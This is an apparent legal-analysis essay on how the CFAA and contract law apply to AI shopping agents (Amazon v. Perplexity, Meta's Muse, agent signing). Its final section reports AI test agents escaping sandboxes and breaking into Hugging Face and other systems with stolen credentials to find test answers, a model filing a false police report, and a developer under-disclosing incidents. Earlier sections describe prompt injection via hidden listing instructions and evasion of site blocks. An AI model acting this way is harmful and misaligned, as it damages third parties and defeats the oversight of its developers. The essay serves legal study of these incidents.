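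Amazon met the CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold much as Facebook had, partly by counting the hours its employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet. At an assumed $100 an hour, 50 hours of work would be enough, so almost any large website that tries to block an agent could meet the threshold. The appeals court later decided the case without considering whether such costs count.

McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about web scraping, called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agentic AI. Its main weakness was that it treated Comet's activity as Perplexity's own without explaining why. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to uphold 'narrow injunction' against Perplexity* (2026), Amazon defended the order on appeal as a "narrow injunction" because it covered only the password-protected parts of the site. A shopping agent needs to use those parts to buy anything.

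Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit for relief. She declined to make Amazon post a bond, which is money set aside to compensate a defendant if an injunction turns out to be wrong. Perplexity appealed the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court suspended the order just before it was due to take effect on March 17.

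Perplexity could therefore keep the agent running on Amazon throughout the appeal. Without the suspension, it would have had to withdraw the agent for more than four months under an order the appeals court later rejected, with no bond to cover its losses.

### Who entered Amazon's computers

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker, also on the panel, said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

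Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser. Safari can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout, yet nobody would say Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages and fills in forms, while Comet's agent moves through the store by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon also cited Perplexity's statement that the agent "behaves like an efficient human shopper."

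Two earlier cases offered partial guidance. In one, Power Ventures lost after its software sent invitations through Facebook accounts. But in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) pointed out that the court in the Power Ventures case had simply assumed the company accessed Facebook's computers. He wrote that the two disputes differed "in several respects," but set out only this difference at that point.

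In *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), a California trial court considered a browser extension called UpVoice. While volunteers used Facebook normally, UpVoice recorded what Facebook sent to their computers and passed it on to BrandTotal. The judge held that collecting data Meta had already sent to its users was not access to Meta's computers. Comet's screenshots reach Perplexity in a similar way. But Comet's agent also clicks and types, which UpVoice did not do, so this case did not settle the matter either.

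The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The panel read "whoever" to mean a person or an organization such as a company, and reasoned that the Assistant is neither. Judge Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."

That step could not decide the case, because a company like Perplexity can enter computers by using tools, just as hackers nearly always use software. The panel therefore also had to decide whether Perplexity used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. It relied on a description in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organizations joined. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never do so directly. The judges held that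 receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, "by themselves," amount to gaining entry, so it was the user who entered, with the Assistant's help.

The panel found further support in the rule of lenity because the CFAA is a criminal statute. If Perplexity committed a crime by entering Amazon's computers, a customer who asked it to buy a kettle might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding the crime. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

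The outcome is easier to defend than a rule based only on the path of the data. Criminals often route attacks through other people's infected computers, so their own machines may never connect to the target, and such a rule would treat the owner of an infected computer as the intruder. Comet's users differ from that owner because they know about the software and ask it to shop. The user's request must therefore matter as well as the connection, but the court did not explain how much weight each carries. An agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers should also be lawful if the request matters more, since its users ask for the same tasks, but it is at risk if the connection matters more.

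The panel's treatment of the California statute is less convincing. That law also applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers seem to cause such input when they send the browser a command to type "kettle" into Amazon's search box. Judge Smith accepted that the California definition might be broader, but said that the user is still the person who accesses Amazon. He did not explain why a user and a company could not both cause the same access.

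### What the court left open

The judges decided only what "access" means in these two statutes, for this system and on the evidence before them, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether a company that exercised more control over its agent would itself access a website. Amazon also remains free to bring other claims, including tort claims, and to set rules for its customers through its terms of service.

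*Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists several claims a website could still bring: trespass to chattels, interference with its business relationships, or breach of the law against defeating copyright protections. Trespass looks difficult in California because *Intel v. Hamidi* requires damage or a measurable loss of use, and an agent that loads pages at a shopper's pace puts little strain on a server.

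Ticketmaster's older case against RMG, which made ticket-buying bots, may help Amazon more. Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, understands that RMG's customers ran the software themselves, with continuing help from the company. Ticketmaster still won an injunction against RMG. Goldman asks whether the customers were Ticketmaster's only proper targets, or whether Amazon should now beat Perplexity on other grounds.

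Amazon first asked the court to rehear the case, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" in its August 18 request, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On September 21, the day after it began blocking Meta's AI agent, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

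The accusation in the new complaint is not evidence, but it could matter a great deal because the appeals court relied on its understanding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. If server logs showed that they do, or that Perplexity controls the agent more closely than the judges understood, the trial court could reach a different answer without contradicting the ruling. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026.

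### Security

Amazon argues that websites need to control which agents enter customers' accounts. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" and said website owners are in the best position to guard against them.

The risk is real in principle, because an AI agent reads text written by strangers and can mistake it for an instruction. A seller might hide an instruction in a product description to buy the most expensive model. If the agent works in a browser where the user is logged in to a bank and an email account, the damage could spread to those accounts.

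Amazon's evidence about Comet was much weaker. Amazon said that several security researchers had confirmed the dangers, but Perplexity replied that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them and that Perplexity had fixed any problems. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon. Amazon also argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option. The judges considered this harm too uncertain, partly because customers who choose to use an agent may not blame Amazon for the agent's mistakes.

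These findings justified refusing an emergency order, but they do not show that Comet is safe. Comet was less than a year old when Amazon asked for the injunction, so there had been little time to collect data on mistaken purchases or stolen accounts. Perplexity's assurances about its improvements do not provide that data.

A user-agent string that identified the Assistant would help Amazon deal with faulty agents but would also let it block all of them. Perplexity won the appeal without identifying its agent, and the panel's interpretation of "access" did not depend on identification. The ruling therefore gives developers no reason under the CFAA to add a string that would expose their products to blocking.

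### Competition and chilled development

Amazon has a commercial reason to keep outside agents away. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and a shopping agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay to promote. Perplexity told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see those advertisements. If agents reduced this revenue by 1%, Amazon would lose about $686 million a year. Amazon also offers its own shopping tools, including Rufus, which recommends products and manages shopping carts.

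Amazon's security concern can be valid even if Amazon also has a commercial motive. Amazon said it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's automated traffic, and advertisers who pay per click would reasonably object to paying for clicks by software. These are good reasons to label agents, but not to exclude them.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a joint brief defending Comet. They argued that Amazon's interpretation would also threaten journalists and researchers who use scrapers and browser extensions to study online platforms. Like Comet, many of those tools work inside accounts that volunteers have agreed to share. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers filed briefs too, which suggests that many industries expected the ruling to affect them.

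After the decision, EFF wrote that large companies too often use the CFAA to "bully upstarts and innovators." The group gives programmers legal advice and says the risk of a CFAA claim comes up frequently, even with developers who only make tools for others to use. EFF's account is useful because its lawyers meet such developers, but it does not show how many of them abandoned a product.

Perplexity's experience is also a poor measure of the effect on smaller companies. It could pay for an appeal, and it got the injunction suspended within days. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that retailers took Amazon's March victory as a sign that they might be able to keep outside agents away from their customers. A developer with less money might have withdrawn its product in March, five months before the appeals court ruled.

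The judges gave considerable weight to these concerns, writing that an injunction would limit consumers' choices, hold back a new technology, and stop Perplexity from fully operating a product on which it had spent large sums. But this reasoning depended heavily on their view that Perplexity had probably broken no law, so it offers less protection to a developer that loses on the meaning of "access."

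### Why the customer's computer became valuable

Lawyers quickly began giving engineering advice based on the opinion. Wilson Sonsini told companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warned that agents that do not route their traffic through the user's computer "will pose greater risk."

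The main alternative to Comet's design is an agent that works in a browser on the developer's servers, often called a cloud browser. The user watches from a distance or comes back later for the result. The two designs differ in ways that matter to users as well as to judges:

| | Browser on the user's computer | Browser on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Login details | Can stay with the user, although screenshots may go to the developer | The developer's servers hold at least an open login session, and sometimes the password |
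| What the website can see | A connection from the user's usual address, which looks like ordinary shopping | A connection from a data center, which is easier to notice and block |
| Developer's control | Shared with the user, who can watch, interrupt or run an old version | Nearly complete, because the developer can record, limit or stop any task |
| Who "accesses" the website | The user, on facts like Comet's | Undecided; possibly the developer |

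Each design is safer in some respects. A developer that stores a million open login sessions is an attractive target, and one break-in could expose many accounts. Keeping the sessions on users' own computers removes that danger. But a cloud browser can be logged in to Amazon and nothing else, so an agent that follows a hidden instruction cannot reach the user's bank account. The developer can also shut down a faulty agent everywhere within minutes.

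Using the customer's computer adds little delay or expense. If buying a kettle takes 20 steps, each with a half-megabyte screenshot, the browser uploads ten megabytes, about as much as a few phone photos. The bigger drawback is that the computer must stay on, whereas a cloud agent can watch a price overnight or compare 50 stores at once while the user's laptop is closed.

The *Amazon* ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason to choose Comet's design even where a cloud agent would be more useful, but no reason to collect less data. Perplexity could take a screenshot of every page in a customer's account without connecting to Amazon directly, while a cloud agent that looked up a single price and kept nothing might still face a CFAA claim.

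Some developers may try to keep both the convenience of the cloud and the legal protection by running the whole browser on their own servers but sending the traffic through a small program on the customer's laptop. Amazon would then see a connection from the customer's home, and the developer's servers would never contact Amazon directly. The program would add nothing for the customer, much like Aereo's thousands of antennas, and a judge might disregard it for the same reason, as the Ninth Circuit's reservation about control would allow.

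The same reservation creates a harder problem for safety. A developer that reviews purchases on its servers, refuses suspicious ones and can stop the agent remotely has more control than one that doesn't. If control can make the developer the one who enters a website, its lawyers may advise against these protections. Makers of file-sharing software faced a similar choice about whether to add filters. The Ninth Circuit did not say that safety checks would count as control. A court could reasonably distinguish a power to stop an agent from a power to direct it, but until one does, developers can't be sure how the checks will be treated.

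Asking users to approve each purchase carries less legal risk, because it makes it easier to argue that they are the ones acting on the website. But as with click-to-dial, a button that people press without reading would support that argument almost as well as a clear summary of the order.

A developer could also run the AI model on the customer's computer. The screenshots would stay there, and no outside server would send instructions, so the design would improve both the customer's privacy and the developer's legal position. But the developer would find it harder to notice misuse or correct mistakes, and the agent could be only as capable as a model that fits on a laptop.

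### What the ruling means for users

If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be liable for that access. The judges tried to protect shoppers from criminal liability, and their opinion makes a CFAA case against an ordinary Comet user look weak, but they did not rule one out in every situation. Amazon allows customers into their own accounts, but *Power Ventures* held that a direct refusal can withdraw permission. Amazon might try sending such a refusal to individual customers who use agents. If a court accepted it, the customer would be entering without authorization, and Perplexity might face a claim for helping. The Ninth Circuit did not consider that possibility.

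Contract claims are a more immediate risk, because customers agree to Amazon's terms when they open an account. Goldman sees a difficult choice. If courts enforce every website's restrictions on the tools people use, people could face serious legal claims for failing to check each site's rules. But Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and website owners need some power to turn away harmful visitors.

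A retailer would gain little by suing a customer over one small purchase. Closing the customer's account would be cheaper, and the customer could then lose access to past orders, subscriptions and digital purchases. The CFAA ruling therefore shifts some of the legal risk from Perplexity to its users, who can stop using the agent but cannot redesign it.

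## Contract terms, blocking and agent identification after the ruling

Less than seven weeks after the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity, Amazon blocked an agent made by Meta, a much larger company, from its store without going to court. Meta had released the personal AI agent, Muse, in early September 2026. On September 20, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a pop-up notice in which Amazon said, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use." Amazon added that its customers had agreed to those conditions. It relied on that contract and did not mention hacking.

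### Why Amazon shut Muse out

Unlike Comet, Muse works in a cloud browser. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine, or simulated computer, for each user, which runs on Meta's infrastructure according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Perplexity won its appeal because, on the evidence so far, its servers never contacted Amazon directly. Meta's servers apparently do, so Amazon might have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than against Perplexity. The notice could support that claim, since *Power Ventures* held that a direct refusal overrides the user's consent.

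But Amazon needed a court's help less this time. Muse's traffic comes from a data center, so a block on it is probably harder to get around than the one Amazon says Perplexity evaded within a day.

Constantin reports that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and that Meta declined. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and of ignoring people's shopping history when it showed them products.

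Meta did not answer reporters' questions about the block, but it had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because login details go into secure storage, which the agent can use without seeing the contents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) found a partial contradiction between the two companies' accounts, but both can be true because Meta's system can store a password that the AI model never reads.

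That separation makes it harder to trick the agent into revealing a password through a hidden instruction on a web page. It does not stop such an instruction from making the agent buy something, because the agent may already be logged in. Meta relies on a second program, Sentinel, to guard against this by allowing an action, blocking it or sending it to the user for approval. Muse also asks before each purchase and keeps a log of its actions. These are sensible precautions, but Meta's announcement gives no figures on mistaken or fraudulent purchases.

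Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because delivery apps in California need a restaurant's agreement under a specific state law, and Amazon cited no similar law on shopping agents in its statement. California passed the delivery law in 2020, after some apps had listed restaurants without asking.

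There is less evidence about other companies' agents. TechSpot says that Amazon is also working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, but names no source. EMARKETER's *Amazon fights back as AI shopping agents threaten ad revenues* says that Amazon had cut off Google's shopping agent before it sued Perplexity. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Amazon also added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to its robots.txt, a public file that sites use to ask bots to stay away. The analyst who noticed the change thought Amazon wanted to stop AI companies from training models on its data, which is a different aim from keeping out a shopper's agent.

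### The retailers that let Muse in

Other companies chose to work with Meta. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online stores, agreed in September to let Muse pay through its Shop Pay checkout (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). Walmart and Best Buy also joined. When Muse launched in Britain in November, it had eight retail partners, including ASOS and Marks and Spencer (AiSeek, 2026, *Meta brings Muse to the UK*).

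According to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by late October, over a quarter of its users shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*).

Amazon's own agent reaches far more people. In May 2026 the company replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which answers by default in the store's search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used it in the year to October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects it to be the "primary shopping agent" for the store. He said few people shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great."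 Amazon contributes to that problem when it blocks outside agents from its store.

Jassy also said that American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't. This does not show that the agent increases spending, because people planning large or complicated purchases may be more likely to ask for help.

Walmart lets outside agents in but controls what they see. They connect through its Agent Gateway, launched in October, which does not show them a customer's purchase history, according to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). This protects privacy, but Manic's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (2026) points out that Walmart also decides which products Meta's Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. If a shopper asks Muse for the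 best kettle under $40, Muse can choose only from the kettles Walmart shows it.

Zuckerberg said that Meta would work with reluctant retailers "on the terms that makes sense for them." Amazon had not joined by the end of October, and the two companies had apparently not gone to court by early December.

### What a contract claim has to prove

The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) says that contracts with users may therefore become a more important tool against agents.

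A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Under California law, a company that sues for breach has to show a valid agreement, its own performance or a valid excuse for not performing, a breach by the other side, and a resulting loss.

Agreement is the easier part for a store whose customers open accounts. The Ninth Circuit usually enforces online terms if the site gave conspicuous notice and the customer clearly signaled agreement, such as by clicking a button next to the notice. A clause added later is harder to enforce against existing customers. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the court held that customers don't have to keep checking a website for changes to the company's terms. Someone who opened an Amazon account in 2010 may therefore never have agreed to a rule about AI agents.

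Amazon's pop-up helps close that gap because it shows people the rule as they are about to break it. If Muse is working alone in the cloud, though, the notice may reach only the software. Amazon could then turn to another pre-AI statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under the Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, though whether a program that continues past a notice has agreed to anything is a separate question.

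In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers to prohibit automated agents explicitly and make the customer's consent conspicuous. They also recommend keeping records of warning letters, blocks, attempts to get around them and any disruption to the business.

Those records matter because loss is difficult to prove. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer buys a $40 kettle from Amazon through an agent. Amazon still makes the sale but loses the 30 cents it would have earned by showing that customer advertisements. A customer who did this twice a month would cost Amazon $7.20 a year, far less than the cost of a lawsuit. If 2.5 million customers did the same, Amazon would lose $18 million a year, but it would have to collect the money from each of them.

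The customer can be liable for a breach when the developer is not, because the customer made the contract with Amazon and the developer may only have supplied the software. This is true even though it would be much simpler to sue the developer for the whole amount.

Amazon could try to show that the developer itself accepted the terms, for instance when its employees opened accounts to test the agent. LinkedIn won its contract claim against hiQ partly because hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon could also sue for inducing breach of contract, an old civil claim against someone who knows about a contract and deliberately causes another person to break it. A warning letter would help prove that the developer knew about the contract, but Amazon would still need to show a breach and a loss.

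Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technologist's blog post, objects to holding developers responsible in this way. If a website's terms can control what software its visitors use, a site could forbid ad blockers and then sue a browser company that builds one in. Sites would rather sue developers than pursue each customer, but the customer chooses the software and decides where to use it. This is a strong argument against a general rule, but it is weaker when a developer promotes its agent for use in a particular store after the store has refused to allow it.

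### How marketplaces word their rules

The restrictions differ by marketplace. For Amazon, the table combines a rule quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) with a requirement Amazon described in its complaint against Perplexity.

| Marketplace | What the rule restricts | How an agent can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools"; AI agents must identify themselves | With Amazon's cooperation |
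| eBay, since February 2026 | Automated tools, including buy-for-me agents, AI bots and systems that try to order without human review | With eBay's permission in advance |
| Shopify stores, since July 2025 | Automated purchases with no final review step | Through Shopify's own checkout tools |

Amazon's rule on robots, like an old statute, may not clearly cover AI agents. An agent that buys one kettle is a robot in a loose sense, but a judge who reads "robots" in light of the words around it might limit the term to tools that collect data. The newer requirement to identify AI agents leaves less room for such a narrow reading.

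Shopify's rule is closer to a safety rule than eBay's, because a final review can catch a mistaken order if the shopper reads it. eBay's rule also mentions human review, but it covers other automated tools too, so an agent that asks its user to approve every order still needs eBay's permission.

### From a line of text to a signature

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is the user-agent string, but software can put any name there. Chrome's string, for example, includes the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari, as Educated Guesswork shows. A criminal's bot could call itself Muse, so websites can't use the string to tell honest agents from dishonest ones.

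A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, have been developing a method called Web Bot Auth. It builds on a 2024 standard for signing web requests and works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
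2. Before the agent requests a page, its software writes down the name of the store's website, where to find the public key, and when the signature begins and expires. It signs these details with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
3. The store fetches the public key and checks the signature, or a security company such as Cloudflare does so for it. The check fails if someone has altered the details, reused the signature at another store or sent it too late.
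4. The store sees which company runs the agent and decides whether to admit it, limit it or turn it away.

No central authority has to issue the keys. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with that company's private key, but not that the agent is reliable or that a customer asked for the purchase.

Card networks have started approving agents themselves. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature, but Visa vets the agents and lists the public keys that merchants check. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced six months earlier, registers agents and issues tokens, which are substitute card numbers that an agent can use within limits set by the customer. Similarly, when Muse pays through Link, a service of the payment company Stripe, Link creates a one-time card number to hide the real one.

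These schemes can reduce fraud, and the networks have a reason to vet agents carefully because disputed payments cost them and their banks money. The schemes also give the networks influence over who can compete. If stores come to expect Visa's approval, stores everywhere may block the agent of a start-up that lacks it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and since late 2025 Amazon's cloud division has offered signing to customers who build agents. The companies' announcements don't show what share of agents' requests are signed or how many stores check for signatures.

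Signing is also easier for some designs than for others. Meta runs Muse on its own computers, so it could keep a private key there and sign every request. Comet runs on its users' computers, where a determined person could copy a key and use it in other software. Perplexity could have its own servers sign each request, but those servers would be involved in every visit to Amazon, which might weaken the argument that only the user accesses the site. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore favors running agents on users' computers, where they have more trouble proving who they are.

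### What a store can do with an agent's name

Identifying agents makes faults easier to trace. Suppose agents place a million orders a month at one store and make 2,000 mistakes, 1,800 of them by a single faulty agent. If the store can recognize that agent, it can block it and prevent 90% of the mistakes. Otherwise, it has to accept all 2,000 or try to block every agent, including the reliable ones.

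A signature protects less against hidden instructions, because an agent that follows a stranger's command still signs its requests correctly. Educated Guesswork points out that a seller can hide such a command even in a product photo. Amazon could scan its listings for these commands. Detection is still unreliable, but where it worked, it would protect customers of all agents, including agents that don't identify themselves.

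In its 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon argued that transparency would also let stores and agent developers discuss how to serve customers better. It went further on Muse, saying that outside agents should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate." Signing every request would satisfy the demand for openness, but it would also make it easier for Amazon to enforce a decision not to participate, so developers still have a reason to keep their agents anonymous.

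Amazon has itself used an AI tool to buy from other businesses without their consent. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* described an experimental tool that listed goods from businesses that did not sell on Amazon and bought them for Amazon's customers. Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, noticed a flurry of orders from email addresses that included "buyforme.amazon." She was pleased with the sales until people started to complain. The addresses showed where the orders came from, which Amazon says Muse did not do, but Burzio learned of the arrangement only after it had begun.

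### Pairing identification with a right of access

A law could require agents to identify themselves and also forbid stores to use that information to favor their own agents. European payment law already combines the two duties. Under a 2015 directive, a company that starts a payment from a customer's bank account has to identify itself to the bank each time. The bank must treat the payment like one the customer made directly, unless it has an objective reason not to. It can refuse access if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorized use, but it has to report the refusal to the regulator. The American bank-data rule of 2024 similarly required banks to apply any refusals consistently and without discrimination.

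A similar rule for shopping would let Amazon block an agent that often placed mistaken orders, but not one that merely ignored its advertisements. It would fit Van Loo's proposal that companies share data with the tools their customers choose. It would also remove one reason for developers to hide their agents.

Amazon could object that a bank holds its customers' money, while a store normally decides how to sell its goods. Ads also pay for part of Amazon's service, so it might raise other prices if agents stopped people from seeing them. Regulators would have to decide which reasons for a refusal are objective, and a large company can afford to argue about that for longer than a start-up. The European rules also require payment companies to obtain authorization first, which would be a minor expense for Meta.

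A more modest rule would require large stores to publish their conditions for agents, apply the same safety conditions to their own agents, and give a specific reason when they block one. Under this rule, Amazon could still have refused Muse for storing passwords unsafely, but it would have had to say what was unsafe and let Meta fix it.

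## AI agents that break into computers unprompted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to go there, whereas shoppers had asked Comet's agent to visit Amazon. Congress wrote the CFAA to deal with break-ins, but the act mainly punishes people who enter computers intentionally, and OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended.

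### What the agents entered

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. It explained in a technical report that it had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The sandbox could still reach an internal service that fetched software packages, and the agents got online through a flaw in that service. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

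About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they accessed five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from July 9 to 13 and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into the account of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company.

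In June, an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check 141,006 of its test runs. It found that its models had entered the live systems of three organizations, the first in April. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that at least two of them had not noticed. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a configuration error and a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a sandbox connected to the internet.

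According to the state's complaint, by November OpenAI had acknowledged to California investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

### Where a hacking claim stands

A lawsuit under the CFAA over Hugging Face would be strong where Amazon's case was weak, and weak where Amazon's was strong.

| What the plaintiff must show | Amazon's claim against Perplexity | A claim over the Hugging Face intrusion |
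|---|---|---|
| The defendant accessed the computers | Failed on appeal, because the user did | Probably, since OpenAI ran the agents itself |
| Without authorization | Disputed | Almost certainly |
| Intentionally | Easy, since shopping on Amazon was the purpose | The main obstacle |
| At least $5,000 in losses | Disputed | Probably easy |

The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool and the person using it as the one who entered Amazon's computers. OpenAI's tests had no separate user, because its own staff started them and its own systems ran the agents. If software cannot be the one who enters a computer, OpenAI is the obvious party to treat as having done so.

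Authorization is also straightforward, because Hugging Face had closed its internal systems to outsiders and a stolen password does not give permission to enter. Some other incidents are less clear. In one, a Claude model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Police who invite tips from the public have arguably authorized anyone to use their tip form, so a false tip may not be unauthorized access even if it wastes their time.

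Hugging Face could count the time its staff spent investigating as a loss, as Facebook did when it sued Power Ventures. An organization that doesn't notice an intrusion has no such loss until someone tells it. By notifying the three organizations, Anthropic may therefore have helped create the losses they would need to sue it.

Intent is much harder to show. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson he would not look to the current statute to bring charges over these intrusions. Paul Ohm, a law professor, took a harsher view at a Senate hearing, saying that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the attack, they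 would read like an indictment with a confession. But a court would still have to decide whether a company can have intent because its software acted as if it had intent.

OpenAI intended its agents to break into computers during the test. That intention was lawful because OpenAI had permission to attack the test systems. An archer who shoots at a target on a private range and hits a passer-by may have been careless or even reckless, but did not intend to shoot anyone.

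Cohen and colleagues suggest another route, through the CFAA clause covering a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage." They argue that turning off safeguards while leaving a capable model some outside connection could be reckless. That is plausible, but the clause applies recklessness only to the damage. The plaintiff still has to prove that the access was intentional, which was already the weak part of the claim.

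Repeated incidents could make intent easier to prove. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know. Anthropic's review found one affected organization for about every 47,000 runs. A company that expected the same rate would expect its agents to enter about 21 organizations' computers over a million runs, without knowing which organizations. But courts have generally been reluctant to treat this kind of statistical knowledge as intent. For example, a carmaker knows that some people will die in its cars, but that knowledge does not legally count as intent to kill them.

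The rule of lenity would also count against prosecutors. In June 2026 President Trump ordered them to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally, but an executive order cannot remove an element of a crime. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the FBI director suggested concentrating on people who create models in order to commit crimes. British prosecutors would face a similar obstacle. The basic offense in the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorized access, as Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out.

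### The Morris worm

The closest precedent dates from November 1988, soon after Congress passed the CFAA. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He wanted to show that security was weak and tried to limit the copying so that the program would go unnoticed. But he misjudged how fast it would spread, and it crashed or stalled computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers.

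In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The government had to prove that he intended to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he intended the damage. Congress later amended the act to set separate levels of fault for damage, including recklessness in the clause that Cohen and colleagues cite.

The Morris case helps a plaintiff by showing that a defendant cannot escape liability just because a program acted by itself, since Morris did not direct the worm after releasing it. But he had designed the worm to enter strangers' computers, while OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves. The two cases would be much more alike if OpenAI had put its agents on the internet and told them to break into any computer they could.

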